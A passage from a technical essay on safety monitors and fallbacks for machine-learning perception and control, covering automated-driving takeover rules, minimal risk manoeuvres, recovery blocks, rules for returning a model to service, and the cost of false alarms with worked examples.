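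A different sensor can solve part of this problem. The rover's lidar measured distances directly, without a trained model, and it does not depend on daylight. It could not have told a pedestrian from a post, but a fallback that drives for only ten seconds can treat every solid object as something it must not hit. Ferreira and colleagues object that a car which stops for every object it senses is too cautious to be useful. That objection is right for a whole journey, but it does not rule out such caution during a brief fallback.

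Ferreira and colleagues also hold that backup sensors cannot deal with familiar objects in unfamiliar forms, such as an overturned lorry. This applies if the backup has to recognise the lorry, but a lidar that only measures distance would register it as an obstacle like any other. For objects outside all the network's categories, they advise against a recovery that relies on finding the correct label, which a distance measurement does not need.

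The fallback can also have an easier task than the model. It may only have to keep the car in its lane and slow down, without overtaking, following a route or making good progress. As the car slows, the fallback doesn't need to sense as far ahead. With the figures used above, a car at 20 metres per second needs a clear view of at least 44 metres, while at 10 metres per second a short-range sensor that reaches 15 metres would be enough.

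Engineers can also design the planner to prepare a stop before the model goes silent. Each time the planner receives a valid list of objects, it calculates one path that continues the journey and another that stops within the space the sensors have just found clear. It sends both to the simple controller. If the next list is missing, the controller follows the stored stopping path without needing a new image.

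How long the car can wait before it starts to brake follows from the same formula. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, it needs about 22 metres to stop. If the last valid list showed 45 metres of clear road, the car can continue at the same speed for

(45 − 22) / 13.9 ≈ 1.65 seconds

and still stop within the clear stretch. Glare that lasts 1.5 seconds would then pass without any braking.

The calculation is safe only if the clear stretch stays clear. Someone walking at 1.5 metres per second covers more than two metres during the glare, enough to step from the kerb into the car's path. The planner must therefore count an area as clear only if nobody could reach it during that time. On a city street with people on the pavement, this may leave almost no clear road, in which case the car has to brake at the first missing list. A motorway without pedestrians leaves much more.

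These measures don't replace the network's ability to recognise people, but they let the car manage without it for a few seconds, which is enough if the car can stop in that time. A safe fallback is harder to provide for the drone over a city. Engineers can give it a list of landing sites chosen in advance, but a field that was empty on the map may be full of people when the drone arrives.

### Handing over to a person

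A person is the most capable fallback and needs no extra hardware, but is slow. A car with Level 3 automation drives itself under certain conditions, and the driver may do something else until the car signals them to take over.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out how such a request, which it calls a transition demand, has to work for automated lane keeping on motorways.

| Stage | What the system has to do |
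|---|---|
| Start of the demand | Warn the driver by a light and by sound or vibration, switch off entertainment on the car's displays, and keep driving |
| After 4 seconds at the latest | Escalate the warning, with vibration unless the car is stationary |
| After 10 seconds at the earliest | Begin a minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver has not taken over |
| During the manoeuvre | Switch on the hazard lights and aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s² |
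| At standstill | Switch itself off and leave the hazard lights on |

The driver has at least ten seconds to take over, during which a car travelling at 130 km/h covers 361 metres. If nobody takes over, braking to a standstill at 4 m/s² takes another nine seconds and 163 metres. For a foreseeable event, such as the end of the permitted road, the system must issue its takeover demand early enough for the car to stop before that point. At 130 km/h, that means more than half a kilometre ahead.

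The driver therefore cannot be the only fallback for a silent pedestrian or vehicle detector. The regulation requires the system to keep operating during the ten-second transition, when it may slow the car but not normally stop it, so something else must monitor the road. As an exception, the minimal risk manoeuvre may begin immediately after a severe failure. Losing a single sensor counts as severe only if something else also makes continued operation unsafe, so a camera blinded by low sun would not normally qualify by itself.

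The system must also check that the driver is able to respond. It must issue a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It may treat the driver as available only if it has detected at least two separate signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver, and after 15 seconds of warning it issues a transition demand. The driver can accept by gripping the wheel, but the system must then confirm that the driver is paying attention, for example by checking that they are looking at the road or the mirrors.

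Ten seconds may not be enough. IOTA's *DfT concern over 10 second rule for all lane keeping systems* reports on research for the UK's Department for Transport (DfT), which concluded that the wide variation in its results raised concerns about the ten-second period. People who had been using a mobile phone took back control more quickly than others, but they often kept using the phone as they began to drive and may not have fully understood what the situation required. The time until the driver touches the wheel is therefore a poor measure of how well this fallback works. The regulation's rule on entertainment does not prevent this phone use, because it covers the car's own displays, not handheld phones.

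### The minimal risk manoeuvre

If the driver does not respond, the system has to reach a safe state without help. The regulation calls this a minimum risk manoeuvre and requires the car to stop where the risk is lowest under the circumstances. That might be the hard shoulder, the slowest lane or, if nothing better is available, the car's current lane. Manufacturers may let the system operate above 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during the manoeuvre.

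Changing lanes requires more sensing than stopping, because the car has to know what is coming from behind. If the sensors detect nothing in the next lane, the United Nations rules require the system to assume that a vehicle is approaching at the limit of their range. In an ordinary traffic lane, the assumed speed is 30 km/h above the speed limit, up to a maximum of 160 km/h.

The system should aim not to force the approaching vehicle to brake harder than 3.7 m/s². Suppose that the car is travelling at 80 km/h on a road with a limit of 130 km/h and wants to move into a slower lane. The assumed vehicle is closing at 80 km/h, or 22.2 metres per second. The rules allow 0.4 seconds before it brakes and require a final gap of half a second, so the rear sensors have to reach at least

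22.2 × 0.4 + 22.2²/(2 × 3.7) + 22.2 × 0.5 ≈ 87 metres.

If the car has already slowed to 50 km/h, the same calculation gives about 145 metres. A fallback that brakes as soon as the model falls silent may leave the car unable to change lanes, so that it stops in its lane, where it is most exposed. Braking late is also dangerous if the forward view is lost. Whether to brake or change lanes first depends on which sensors still work, so the fallback needs a signal that identifies which component has fallen silent.

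China's new rules put more emphasis on leaving the lane. Its first mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, covers cars and goods vehicles with Level 3 and Level 4 systems but not automated parking, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). A Level 4 system needs no driver within its operational design domain. Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026) reports that the February 2026 draft required a Level 3 car to carry out a "minimal risk strategy" if its driver did not respond. The system had to be able to move the car to a place where it would not obstruct traffic and stop it there.

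The self-published car blog 汽车显微镜 (2026) gives more detail about the later approval draft in *根据自动驾驶新国标，当系统出现故障时，必须执行的“最小风险策略”包含哪些步骤？*. According to the post, the car must slow down gradually, switch on its hazard lights, change to the emergency lane if safe, and then stop and lock the automated system. If it cannot change lanes, it stops at the right-hand edge of its own lane. The post gives the driver's response time as at least 10 seconds in one passage and 15 in another, so neither figure is a reliable guide to the final standard. It adds that a Level 4 car may not rely on remote takeover as its main response.

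Regulation No. 157 has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. The figures here come from the version that took effect in January 2023. A broader regulation for automated driving systems, provisionally No. 185, is still pending in December 2026. The United Nations (2026) circulated the draft on 30 July, and it will be adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months. UN News (2026) reports that the draft requires automated driving systems to drive at least as well as a competent human. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) lists a proposal to exempt lane keeping systems from the older rules if they are approved under the new ones. China's standard takes effect on 1 July 2027. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards (2026)*, an online guide to the country's rules, gives its publication date as 30 July 2026.

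Once the car has stopped, the UN rules forbid it to move off again without a person's input, and the driver can reactivate the system only after restarting the engine. Shanghai's rules for test and demonstration vehicles, which took effect in October 2026, require the car to make a minimal-risk response and the operator to send staff to an immobilised driverless vehicle within 15 minutes. They also normally require one remote safety officer per car, or one for every three cars with special approval.

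## Repairing the output and returning the model to service

A fallback disrupts the drive because the car slows down, changes lanes or stops. Engineers can reduce this disruption by repairing a rejected output so that the planner can use it, or by returning control to the model as soon as that is safe. Repairing an output doesn't show that the model will be right on the next frame, so engineers need separate evidence before they trust the model again.

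### Getting a usable output now

The simplest repair is to wait for the next frame. If a monitor rejects a fifth of the images of a road sign, and the rejections are independent, it rejects three images in a row less than 1% of the time. But a problem in one frame usually affects the next one too. Yang and Wang's simulated glare spoiled 12 frames in a row, so waiting for one more frame would seldom have helped.

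If engineers know what has spoiled an image, they can try to clean it. Ferreira and colleagues list methods that remove haze, water drops or sensor noise, correct the exposure, or fill in pixels that a damaged sensor has lost. Most recent noise filters are autoencoders that learn to rebuild an image without a particular kind of damage. Khokhar and colleagues point out that an autoencoder used to detect errors can also clean images, because its rebuilt image can go to the classifier instead of the original.

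Cleaning an image works only if the information is still there. Haze lowers the contrast but leaves a pedestrian's outline, whereas a saturated pixel has the same maximum value whatever is in front of the camera. A network that fills in a saturated area has to infer the contents from the surroundings, and if those show empty road, it will most likely fill in more road. The monitor might well accept the result because the repaired image looks ordinary. Engineers should therefore mark filled-in areas as unexamined.

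Another model or sensor may supply the answer instead. Ferreira and colleagues mention backup sensors and high-resolution sensors. The high-resolution sensors need too much time or energy for regular use, so they examine only the doubtful part of the scene.

A broader label may also be enough when no specific label passes the monitor. Suppose a network gives "car" a probability of 0.48 and "truck" 0.44, and the monitor requires 0.8. Neither label passes, but "vehicle" does, with 0.92. Ferreira and colleagues suggest this as an untested extension of earlier work. It helps when the planner would treat both objects alike. If the probability is split between a pedestrian and a statue, the planner has to assume a pedestrian anyway.

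*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) applies a related idea to measurements. It starts with a controller that would keep the system safe if perception were perfect, and adjusts the perception model's output so that the controller stays safe. The method uses a "perception contract", which bounds the model's errors, to work back from an output to the true states that could have produced it. For example, if a distance estimate is never wrong by more than 5 metres, a reading of 40 metres means a true distance between 35 and 45, and the controller can brake for 35. The guarantee depends on the bound, and a bound on distance errors does not help with a pedestrian the network has missed.

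### Recovery blocks

A recovery block puts several alternatives in a fixed order. The scheme is decades old and comes from conventional software. For classifiers it works like this:

1. Run the first classifier and apply an acceptance test to its output. A monitor can serve as the test.
2. If the output passes, deliver it and stop.
3. If it fails, run the next classifier on the same input and test that output.
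4. If every alternative fails, deliver nothing.

Khokhar and colleagues recommend running fast classifiers first to keep the average time low. They also put strict classifiers first, meaning those that let few errors through even if they reject a lot, because the later classifiers hardly ever run if the first one hardly ever rejects anything.

The worst case is slow because every alternative has to run in turn. In the motorway example with the stationary lorry, about 40 milliseconds of the time budget were left. Running one more network that takes 50 milliseconds and is also rejected would exceed that, and the car would not stop in time.

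Khokhar and colleagues built two recovery blocks for their network, metro and software data. The first had four monitored classifiers, and the second added a decision tree after them, checked only by the 0.8 threshold on its probabilities. The table gives each member's results when it runs alone, as average percentages of all inputs.

| Order | Classifier | Check | Withheld | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
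| 1 | Logistic regression | input and output | 35.2 | 2.9 |
| 2 | Boosted trees | input and output | 16.9 | 2.6 |
| 3 | Random forest | input | 15.9 | 2.7 |
| 4 | Decision tree | input | 13.8 | 1.6 |
| 5 (second block only) | Decision tree | output | 0 | 10.4 |

Both blocks delivered about as many correct outputs as a random forest without a monitor. The first also turned many errors into omissions, although a vote among monitored classifiers removed more errors. The second never withheld an output, because its last member, the decision tree that is always fully confident, passes its own test every time. Inputs that four stricter alternatives had rejected therefore went to the member with the highest error rate.

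The difference is clearest on the kinds of attack and fault that the researchers left out of the training data. The second block rejected none of these inputs, while the first rejected 73% in the network data, 48% in the software data and 98% in the metro data. On images, a block of five monitored networks rejected 82% of the altered faces but only 19% of the altered flower pictures and 12% of the altered food pictures.

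The four members of the first block were also less varied than they seemed. The boosted trees and the random forest used the same type of input check and rejected nearly the same inputs. Each left errors on just under 3% of inputs, and they were wrong together on about 3%, so they shared nearly all their errors. When the boosted trees' output failed its test, running the random forest rarely changed the outcome.

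When all the alternatives share a blind spot, the best outcome is silence after the longest possible delay. The worst is a wrong output, and adding alternatives makes it more likely. Suppose that none of the models has a category for dogs, and that each acceptance test catches 90% of wrong answers. With one model, 10% of the wrong answers get through. With four models and independent tests, the share is

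1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%,

because the block delivers the first answer that any test accepts. A recovery block is useful for inputs that defeat one model and not another. On inputs that defeat them all, it is worse than a single monitored model.

### Why the model should not resume at once

Returning control from the fallback to the model as soon as the alarm stops makes the system switch back and forth, which control engineers call chattering. In the pendulum that Nesti and colleagues built, if the neural network had resumed at an instability index of 0.99, just inside the limit of 1, one poor command could have pushed the index over the limit again within milliseconds. They warn that alternating between two controllers can itself make a system unstable.

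They solved this by using separate thresholds for leaving and returning, known as hysteresis. Control passed from the network at an index of 1 and returned to it only below 0.1, a value they chose by trial. The index grows with the square of the deviation, so at 0.1 the rod is about a third as far from balance as at 1.

A wide gap between the thresholds for giving up and regaining control may be unnecessary. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested a delivery robot that had to stay within a metre of its path. They varied the return threshold between 80% and 100% of its limit in simulation and found no systematic effect. Their design already had a gap, because the main controller gave up control at the edge of a large region and regained it only inside a smaller one.

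A minimum time out of service is the other common remedy, and the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) notes that engineers can combine it with hysteresis. *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023) uses a stricter version, in which a learned controller resumes only after the risk has stayed acceptable for a set number of seconds. This protects against returning the model to service because the monitor happened to miss a wrong output. If persistent glare makes every output wrong and the monitor catches 80% of them, a rule that needs one accepted frame will return the model after about five frames on average. A rule that needs ten in a row will almost never return it, if the misses are independent.

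Long waits also magnify the effect of false alarms. Suppose a monitor checks 20 frames a second and rejects 2% of good frames, independently of one another. If the model must go five seconds without a rejection before it returns to service, it will be unavailable for about 16 seconds on average.

Jäger and colleagues return control to the main controller when the robot is back near its path, rather than after a fixed time. In 1,000 simulated runs with a fault in the main controller, recovery took between 0.8 and 4.4 seconds, with a mean of about 2.5. A timer long enough for the slowest case would have kept the main controller out almost twice as long as necessary on average. On the real robot, a jump in the planned route once caused a false alarm, and the main controller was back after a single 50-millisecond cycle. However, because the robot's position is the only check, a controller that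 still has its fault will drive the robot off its path again.

A self-test checks the component itself. Khokhar and colleagues describe test libraries that periodically check hardware and software. If a check fails, someone has to repair or replace the component. Before each return to service, engineers could run the model on stored images with known answers. This would reveal a broken processor or corrupted weights, and reloading the software from a clean copy might fix the weights. Detecting a dirty lens requires a live scene and a second sensor for comparison, because stored images do not pass through the camera.

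The strictest remedy is a lockout that only a person can clear. The original Simplex architecture disabled a rejected controller until someone re-enabled it by hand, as Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) report in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. The rover that Nesti and colleagues built also needed an operator's acknowledgement after a safety stop. A lockout reliably prevents chattering, but every false alarm then keeps the component out of service until a person clears the lockout. It adds safety only if that person can find out what went wrong, because re-enabling the component without investigating is no safer than having a timer do it.

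### The neural Simplex architecture

Phan and colleagues wanted the neural network to regain control automatically and to perform better when it did. They proposed two rules for switching back to it from the simple controller. Under the first, the system simulates the network in control for a number of time steps and switches back only if the monitor would not have to intervene. They used this rule for a simulated pendulum and for an artificial pancreas, which controls a diabetic patient's insulin.

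The second rule requires a minimum distance from the switching boundary. They used it for a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 metres per second and maximum braking of 1.6 m/s². At full speed, the simple controller takes over if the next step would bring the rover closer to an obstacle than

0.2 + 0.8²/(2 × 1.6) + 0.01 = 0.41 metres,

which is a safety margin, the braking distance and a small allowance for gaps between the sensors. The network returns only when the nearest obstacle is at least

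0.41 + 5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.81 metres

away. The extra 0.4 metres is the distance the rover covers at top speed in five steps of a tenth of a second.

According to Phan and colleagues, the choice of return rule does not affect safety, because the monitor can intervene again as soon as the network resumes. That is true under their assumption that the monitor has the full and correct state of the system. A monitor for a perception model misses some errors, so returning the model to service too early can let more wrong outputs through.

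While the simple controller drives the rover, the network runs in shadow mode: it keeps proposing commands, but they are not carried out. At each step, a simulation works out where the proposed command would have led. The training program heavily penalises any command that would have triggered the switch, including the one that caused the handover, and updates the network. Of 10,000 simulated journeys, 456 triggered the switch, which led to about 71,000 updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without the simple controller from 1,000 random starting points.

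| Result | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |
| Would have triggered the switch | 100 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |

Three million further samples of ordinary training helped less than these 71,000 updates, probably because the updates concentrated on situations that the network handled badly. But the obstacles stood in the same places throughout training and testing, so the result is good evidence that retraining can correct an error in a recurring scene, but weaker evidence that it can do so in new scenes.

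The penalty for bad commands also matters. In a separate test with the pendulum, Phan and colleagues trained some networks on data in which a safe command replaced every dangerous one. Those networks gave a dangerous command in every one of the 1,000 test runs. Networks trained on their own mistakes, with a penalty for them, gave no dangerous commands.

Later work changes where the training data come from. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) favours training on the simple controller's own commands, which Phan and colleagues had avoided, over shadow mode, because it needs no simulation and so has less overhead. In *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024), the network keeps learning on the real machine, and a verified "teacher" takes over when necessary and corrects unsafe learning. The design aims to keep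 the machine safe whether or not the learning succeeds.

Jäger and colleagues do not retrain their robot's network during operation. The network had learned from recordings of a person steering the robot. In three runs on an urban track, it needed about one intervention per run, none much longer than a second, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path. Three runs are too few to estimate how often the network would fail.

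### Retraining a perception model

Retraining in operation is harder for a model that interprets images, because a rejected image comes without the correct label, whereas a simulation can show at once that a command leads into a wall. Ferreira and colleagues describe the usual industrial practice of storing images during operation and labelling them later, by hand or with the help of other sensors or models. Engineers then retrain the network offline, taking care to keep it from losing what it learned earlier. They also have to recalibrate the monitor for the new network.

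A collection of rejected images contains only the errors that the monitor caught. It would omit, for example, the two confident mislabellings that Yang and Wang's monitor missed. Engineers therefore also need a random sample of accepted images, or images on which two sensors disagreed.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

Glare passes without any repair, so a lockout would be a poor choice. The car can follow its stored path or brake gently, and the model can return to service once the brightness has been normal for a short run of accepted frames.

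A dirty lens stays dirty until it is cleaned, so a model that returns on a five-second timer alone will fail and fall silent again every five seconds for the rest of the journey. Software that removes water drops from the image may help in light rain, and a backup camera may help in worse conditions. Otherwise, the model should stay out of service until the car has cleaned the lens and a live comparison with another sensor has confirmed that the view is clear. If cleaning fails, a lockout makes sense, because a person can see the dirt and wipe it off.

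A learned error is the most misleading of the three. Suppose a network trained on summer pictures misses pedestrians in winter coats at a particular bus stop. Ferreira and colleagues note that neither noise removal nor a backup sensor can handle this kind of change, and suggest looking for features that stay the same, such as faces. The alarm stops once the car has driven past. Neither the self-test nor a technician then finds anything wrong, so every return rule puts the model back in service, and it fails at the same bus stop the next day. The car therefore needs to record where the alarm occurred, and engineers should exclude that place or condition from the operational design domain until they have retrained and retested the network.

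Engineers can rarely identify the cause of a single alarm, but they can often infer it from a series. Repeated alarms wherever the car goes suggest a camera fault, while alarms that recur at one place on different days suggest an error the model has learned. Engineers can start by requiring a short wait before the model returns to service and make the rule stricter as alarms accumulate, for example by requiring a live sensor test after the second alarm in ten minutes and a lockout after the third.

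## What false alarms cost the whole system

A monitor checks thousands of outputs an hour, so even a very low false-alarm rate per output adds up to frequent interruptions. Suppose a pedestrian detector delivers ten lists of objects a second and its monitor wrongly rejects 0.1% of the correct ones. The monitor checks 36,000 lists an hour and raises 36 false alarms. Suppose also that the detector makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and the monitor catches 95% of them. In 1,000 hours, the monitor raises 0.95 real alarms on average and 36,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in 38,000 is real.

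Catching more errors would barely raise the share of alarms that are real, because errors are so rare. Even with perfect detection coverage, only one alarm in 36,000 would be real. For one alarm in ten to be real, the monitor could wrongly reject only about one correct list in 4.2 million.

Published tests hide this problem because researchers usually test monitors on data in which errors are common. In the network-traffic experiment described earlier, 44% of the alarms were justified, but the model was wrong on 12% of the inputs. If the model had erred once in a thousand inputs and the monitor had worked equally well, only about 0.6% of the alarms would have been justified.

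### From alarms to lost service

A false alarm costs more than one output if the fallback keeps control for a while. If the model runs for a time *U* between alarms and each alarm takes it out of service for a time *D*, its availability is

*U* / (*U* + *D*).

With 36 false alarms per hour of service, *U* is 100 seconds. If each alarm stops service for ten seconds, availability is 100/110, or about 91%. If each alarm stops service for ten minutes, because the car has to stop and someone has to restart it, availability falls to 14%. To reach 99.9% with ten-second interruptions, the model would have to run for about 2.8 hours between false alarms, which allows one wrongly rejected output in 100,000.

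Availability depends on how false alarms are grouped as well as on their rate per output, and they often come in bursts. Suppose the same 0.1% of outputs fall in runs of 20, for instance because wet asphalt triggers false alarms for two seconds at a time. The model is then unavailable for about 12 seconds in every 2,000, which gives an availability of 99.4%. Engineers therefore need to count interruptions as well as rejected outputs.

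### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that keep a monitor's benefit and its price apart. They give each output a safety score and a mission score, which reflect what happens to the system afterwards, and compare the averages:

- safety gain: the safety score with the monitor minus the score without it;
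- residual hazard: the safety score that a perfect model would achieve minus the score with the monitor;
- availability cost: the mission score without the monitor minus the score with it.

In the simplest version, every wrong output that gets through counts as one unit of hazard, and every correct output that the monitor rejects counts as one unit of lost mission. The measures are then shares of all outputs. Take 1,000 frames from a monitored detector:

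| | Detector correct | Detector wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 855 | 10 |
| Withheld | 95 | 40 |

The safety gain is 40/1,000 = 0.040, the residual hazard is 0.010 and the availability cost is 0.095. The safety gain and the residual hazard always add up to the unmonitored model's hazard, which is 0.050 here.

This version treats all errors as equally bad, although missing a pedestrian on the pavement is usually harmless. It also treats each output as a separate event. Guerin and colleagues used a driving simulator to show how much this matters. In their scene, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. The monitor checked the contrast of the image and looked for objects that appeared too suddenly to be plausible, and any alarm stopped the car. The researchers ran the scene 53 times with smoke, sun flare, noise and other disturbances in the image.

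| Scored by | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor removed three-quarters of the hazard with little downside when scored image by image. But when scored by what happened to the car, it prevented only half of the accidents and cut driving time by 80%. An alarm ended the run, so rejecting one early frame meant losing all the frames that followed. A car that could resume driving would lose less. The estimate of the benefit is also rough, because 15% of 53 runs is only about eight accidents.

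Salvi and colleagues applied the same measures to street scenes and counted only dangerous errors, meaning a missed car in the path ahead. Their neural-network monitor had a safety gain of 0.0048, about 85% of the hazard, but an availability cost of 0.77. It raised about 160 false alarms for each dangerous error it caught, even though dangerous errors were far more common in this data (about one image in 200) than they should be on the road. The researchers' own rule-based monitor had an availability cost of only 0.03 but caught none of the dangerous errors. The data contained only about a dozen dangerous errors, too few to rank the monitors reliably.

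### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues used the three measures to test what happens when several monitors guard one model. They ran their runway network on 2,212 synthetic images of landings at 79 runways, none of which were in its training data. They counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway, drew its box too inaccurately or reported a runway that was not there. By this strict standard, the network failed on 20.2% of the images.

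Three of the monitors described earlier (the design-domain check, the image statistics and the box monitor) checked each image in turn, and an alarm from any of them was enough to reject it.

| Monitors in use | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| Design domain | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 |
| Image statistics | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 |
| Box monitor | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 |
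| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 |

Together the monitors rejected about half of the images that caused errors. Their combined safety gain was close to the sum of their separate gains, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that the monitors complement each other. The combined availability cost was about 0.3, which means the system lost 39% of the network's correct answers. They conclude that such levels of availability are too low for safety-critical use.

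The monitors also caught only slightly more errors than random rejection would have. Together, the three monitors rejected 40.8% of all images and caught 48% of the errors, while rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught 40.8% of the errors. The error rate was 20.2% across all images and only fell to 17.7% among those that passed. Almost all of this improvement comes from the box monitor, which caught about twice as many errors as chance would. The two input checks hardly did better than chance on these ordinary images.

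The image statistics played a larger role in the second experiment, in which the researchers added fog, blur, noise or excess brightness to the same images at three levels of severity. The position data stayed the same, so the design-domain check could not detect these changes. The table gives some of the results for the image statistics alone.

| Corruption | Hazard without monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
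|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy noise | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0 | 0.184 |
| Light noise | 0.319 | 0.319 | 0 | 0.679 |
| Heavy fog | 0.293 | 0.281 | 0.012 | 0.666 |
| Medium frosted blur | 0.386 | 0.060 | 0.327 | 0.134 |

In heavy noise, the image check removed the entire hazard of 0.816 by rejecting every image, while the box monitor removed only 0.047. The image check also rejected nearly every image in light noise, where the network was still right two times out of three. In frosted blur, it caught 16% of the errors while rejecting 19% of the images, which is worse than rejecting images at random.

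Dario and colleagues accept a high rejection rate for abnormal images because such images are rare. That is reasonable for heavy noise, which probably means the camera is broken. It is less reasonable for fog, which can cover an airport for a whole morning and would silence the detector on every approach, even though heavy fog raised the network's error rate only from 20% to 29%.

### When a false alarm is dangerous

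The discussion so far has treated a false alarm as only a loss of service. The general safety standard IEC 61508 likewise classes the needless activation of a protective system as a "safe failure", because the equipment ends up in its safe state. The process industry, which has decades of experience with automatic shutdowns, takes needless activation more seriously. In *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, Lundteigen and Rausand (2008) list lost production, stress on equipment and hazards while operators bring the plant back into operation. Their teaching slides, *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, add cases in which the activation itself is the hazard, such as an airbag that inflates while the car is moving.

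Needless braking, like needless airbag deployment, can itself cause harm. Suppose two cars are travelling at 90 km/h, one second (25 metres) apart, and the first brakes at 8 m/s² for an obstacle that does not exist. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², the second car hits the first with a speed difference of about 52 km/h. If the first car brakes at only 4 m/s², the gap never falls below 11 metres. The harm from a false alarm therefore depends on how the fallback responds.

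*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for an emergency brake that reacts to pedestrians, rates missing a pedestrian as a more severe hazard than braking needlessly. However, the driver can still brake if the system misses a pedestrian, but has no chance to counteract needless braking, which can also be fatal. In a car without an attentive driver, nobody can correct either error. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) leaves needless braking out of its calculation but proposes adding it by estimating how often the conditions for a false alarm occur, then modelling the distance and braking of the cars behind and the harm at each impact speed.

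Adding a second safety channel can make a car brake for an object that isn't there. *The Safety Shell* (2023) compares several designs for automated driving in tests where only the second channel reported a ghost object. The car with a single channel was unaffected, but two designs that answered any alarm with a fixed intervention braked severely and lost availability.

Frequent alarms also wear down the people who handle them. If each of the 36 false alarms an hour led to a takeover request, the driver would have to respond every 100 seconds of automated driving and could make a mistake each time. Ye (2020) warns in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* that frequent trips destroy operators' trust in a safety function, leading them to bypass it temporarily or permanently. The same pattern appears on roads and in clinics. A monitor that catches 95% of errors but is off half the time catches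 fewer than 48% overall, which is worse than a monitor that catches 60% and stays on. The process-industry standard IEC 61511 therefore requires engineers to specify a maximum rate of false trips for each safety function. According to Ye, engineers often ignore this requirement because the standards provide no formulas and a false trip counts as a safe failure.

### The condition for net harm

A monitor makes the system less safe if its false alarms do more harm than its real alarms prevent. Let

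- *p* be the share of situations in which the model makes a dangerous error;
- *c* the share of those in which the monitor raises the alarm in time;
- *f* the share of all other situations in which it raises a false alarm;
- *B* the average harm that the fallback prevents after a real alarm;
- *H* the average harm that it causes after a false one.

Per situation, the monitor prevents harm of *pcB* and causes harm of (1 − *p*)*fH*. There is net harm if (1 − *p*)*fH* > *pcB*, which means

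*H*/*B* > *pc* / ((1 − *p*)*f*).

The right-hand side is the number of real alarms per false alarm. This applies the cost rule for a single output to the whole system, but replaces a fixed cost of silence with the harm the fallback does.

For the pedestrian detector at the start of this section, the right-hand side is about 1/38,000. If each real alarm prevents a crash, and one needless stop in 10,000 causes an equally bad rear-end crash, then in 1,000 hours the monitor prevents 0.95 crashes and causes 3.6, so the car would be safer without it.

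A monitor can be useful overall and still be too sensitive. Suppose that engineers can choose between two settings. The first catches 90% of the dangerous errors and raises 100 false alarms in 1,000 hours. The second catches 95% and raises 1,000. With the same risk from each needless stop, the first prevents 0.9 crashes and causes 0.01, a net gain of 0.89. The second prevents 0.95 and causes 0.1, a net gain of 0.85. In general, a more sensitive setting lowers total safety if

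(1 − *p*) × (rise in *f*) × *H* > *p* × (rise in *c*) × *B*.

An experiment with a simulated artificial pancreas puts measured numbers into the condition. *KnowSafe* (2023) compares several "safety engines", which watch an insulin pump's controller and override it when they predict dangerous blood sugar. One of them used a single trained model, which took over whenever its own doses drifted too far from the controller's. It corrected 85.4% of the runs that would otherwise have become hazardous. It also intervened in 96.9% of the safe runs and created a new hazard in 21.3% of them. If all hazards count equally, it does net harm when

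0.213 × (1 − *p*) > 0.854 × *p*,

so when fewer than about 20% of runs are hazardous.

In the test, 37% of the runs were hazardous because the researchers had injected faults and attacks, so this engine corrected more than twice as many hazards as it created. But if a patient's pump went wrong in one run out of 100, the engine would correct about 85 hazards and create about 2,100 in 10,000 runs.

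The paper's own engine corrected 92.8% of the hazardous runs. It intervened in 5.4% of the safe runs but created no new hazards in them. A rule-based engine raised about twice as many false alarms as one of the trained engines but created far fewer new hazards, apparently because its interventions were milder. Counting all hazards equally is a simplification, since blood sugar slightly above the range is much less urgent than a severe low.

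### A break-even rate for robots

In some systems a needless intervention costs only time, and the same comparison then gives a break-even false-alarm rate. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculated it for two models that control a simulated robot arm from camera images and written instructions. An alarm stops the attempt, resets the scene and starts again. A real alarm saves the rest of an attempt that would have failed anyway, while a false alarm wastes an attempt that would have succeeded. The break-even rate is

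*f*\* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (average saving per failed attempt) / (cost of a false alarm).

With the first model, 13.7% of attempts failed, so *p*/(1 − *p*) is 0.159. The researchers measured costs in resets and valued a typical successful attempt at a tenth of one. A simple monitor, which raised an alarm when the arm had stopped making progress, caught 88% of the failures, but on average only at step 133 of 220. It saved 0.079 resets per failed attempt, and each false alarm cost about 1.24. The break-even rate is therefore

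0.159 × 0.079 / 1.24 ≈ 1.0%.

The actual false-alarm rate was 7.25%, so the robot would have finished its tasks more efficiently without the monitor. For the second model, the break-even rate was 0.45% and the actual rate was 7.04%. Even a detector that recognised every failing attempt at its first step would break even at a false-alarm rate of only 2% to 3.3%.

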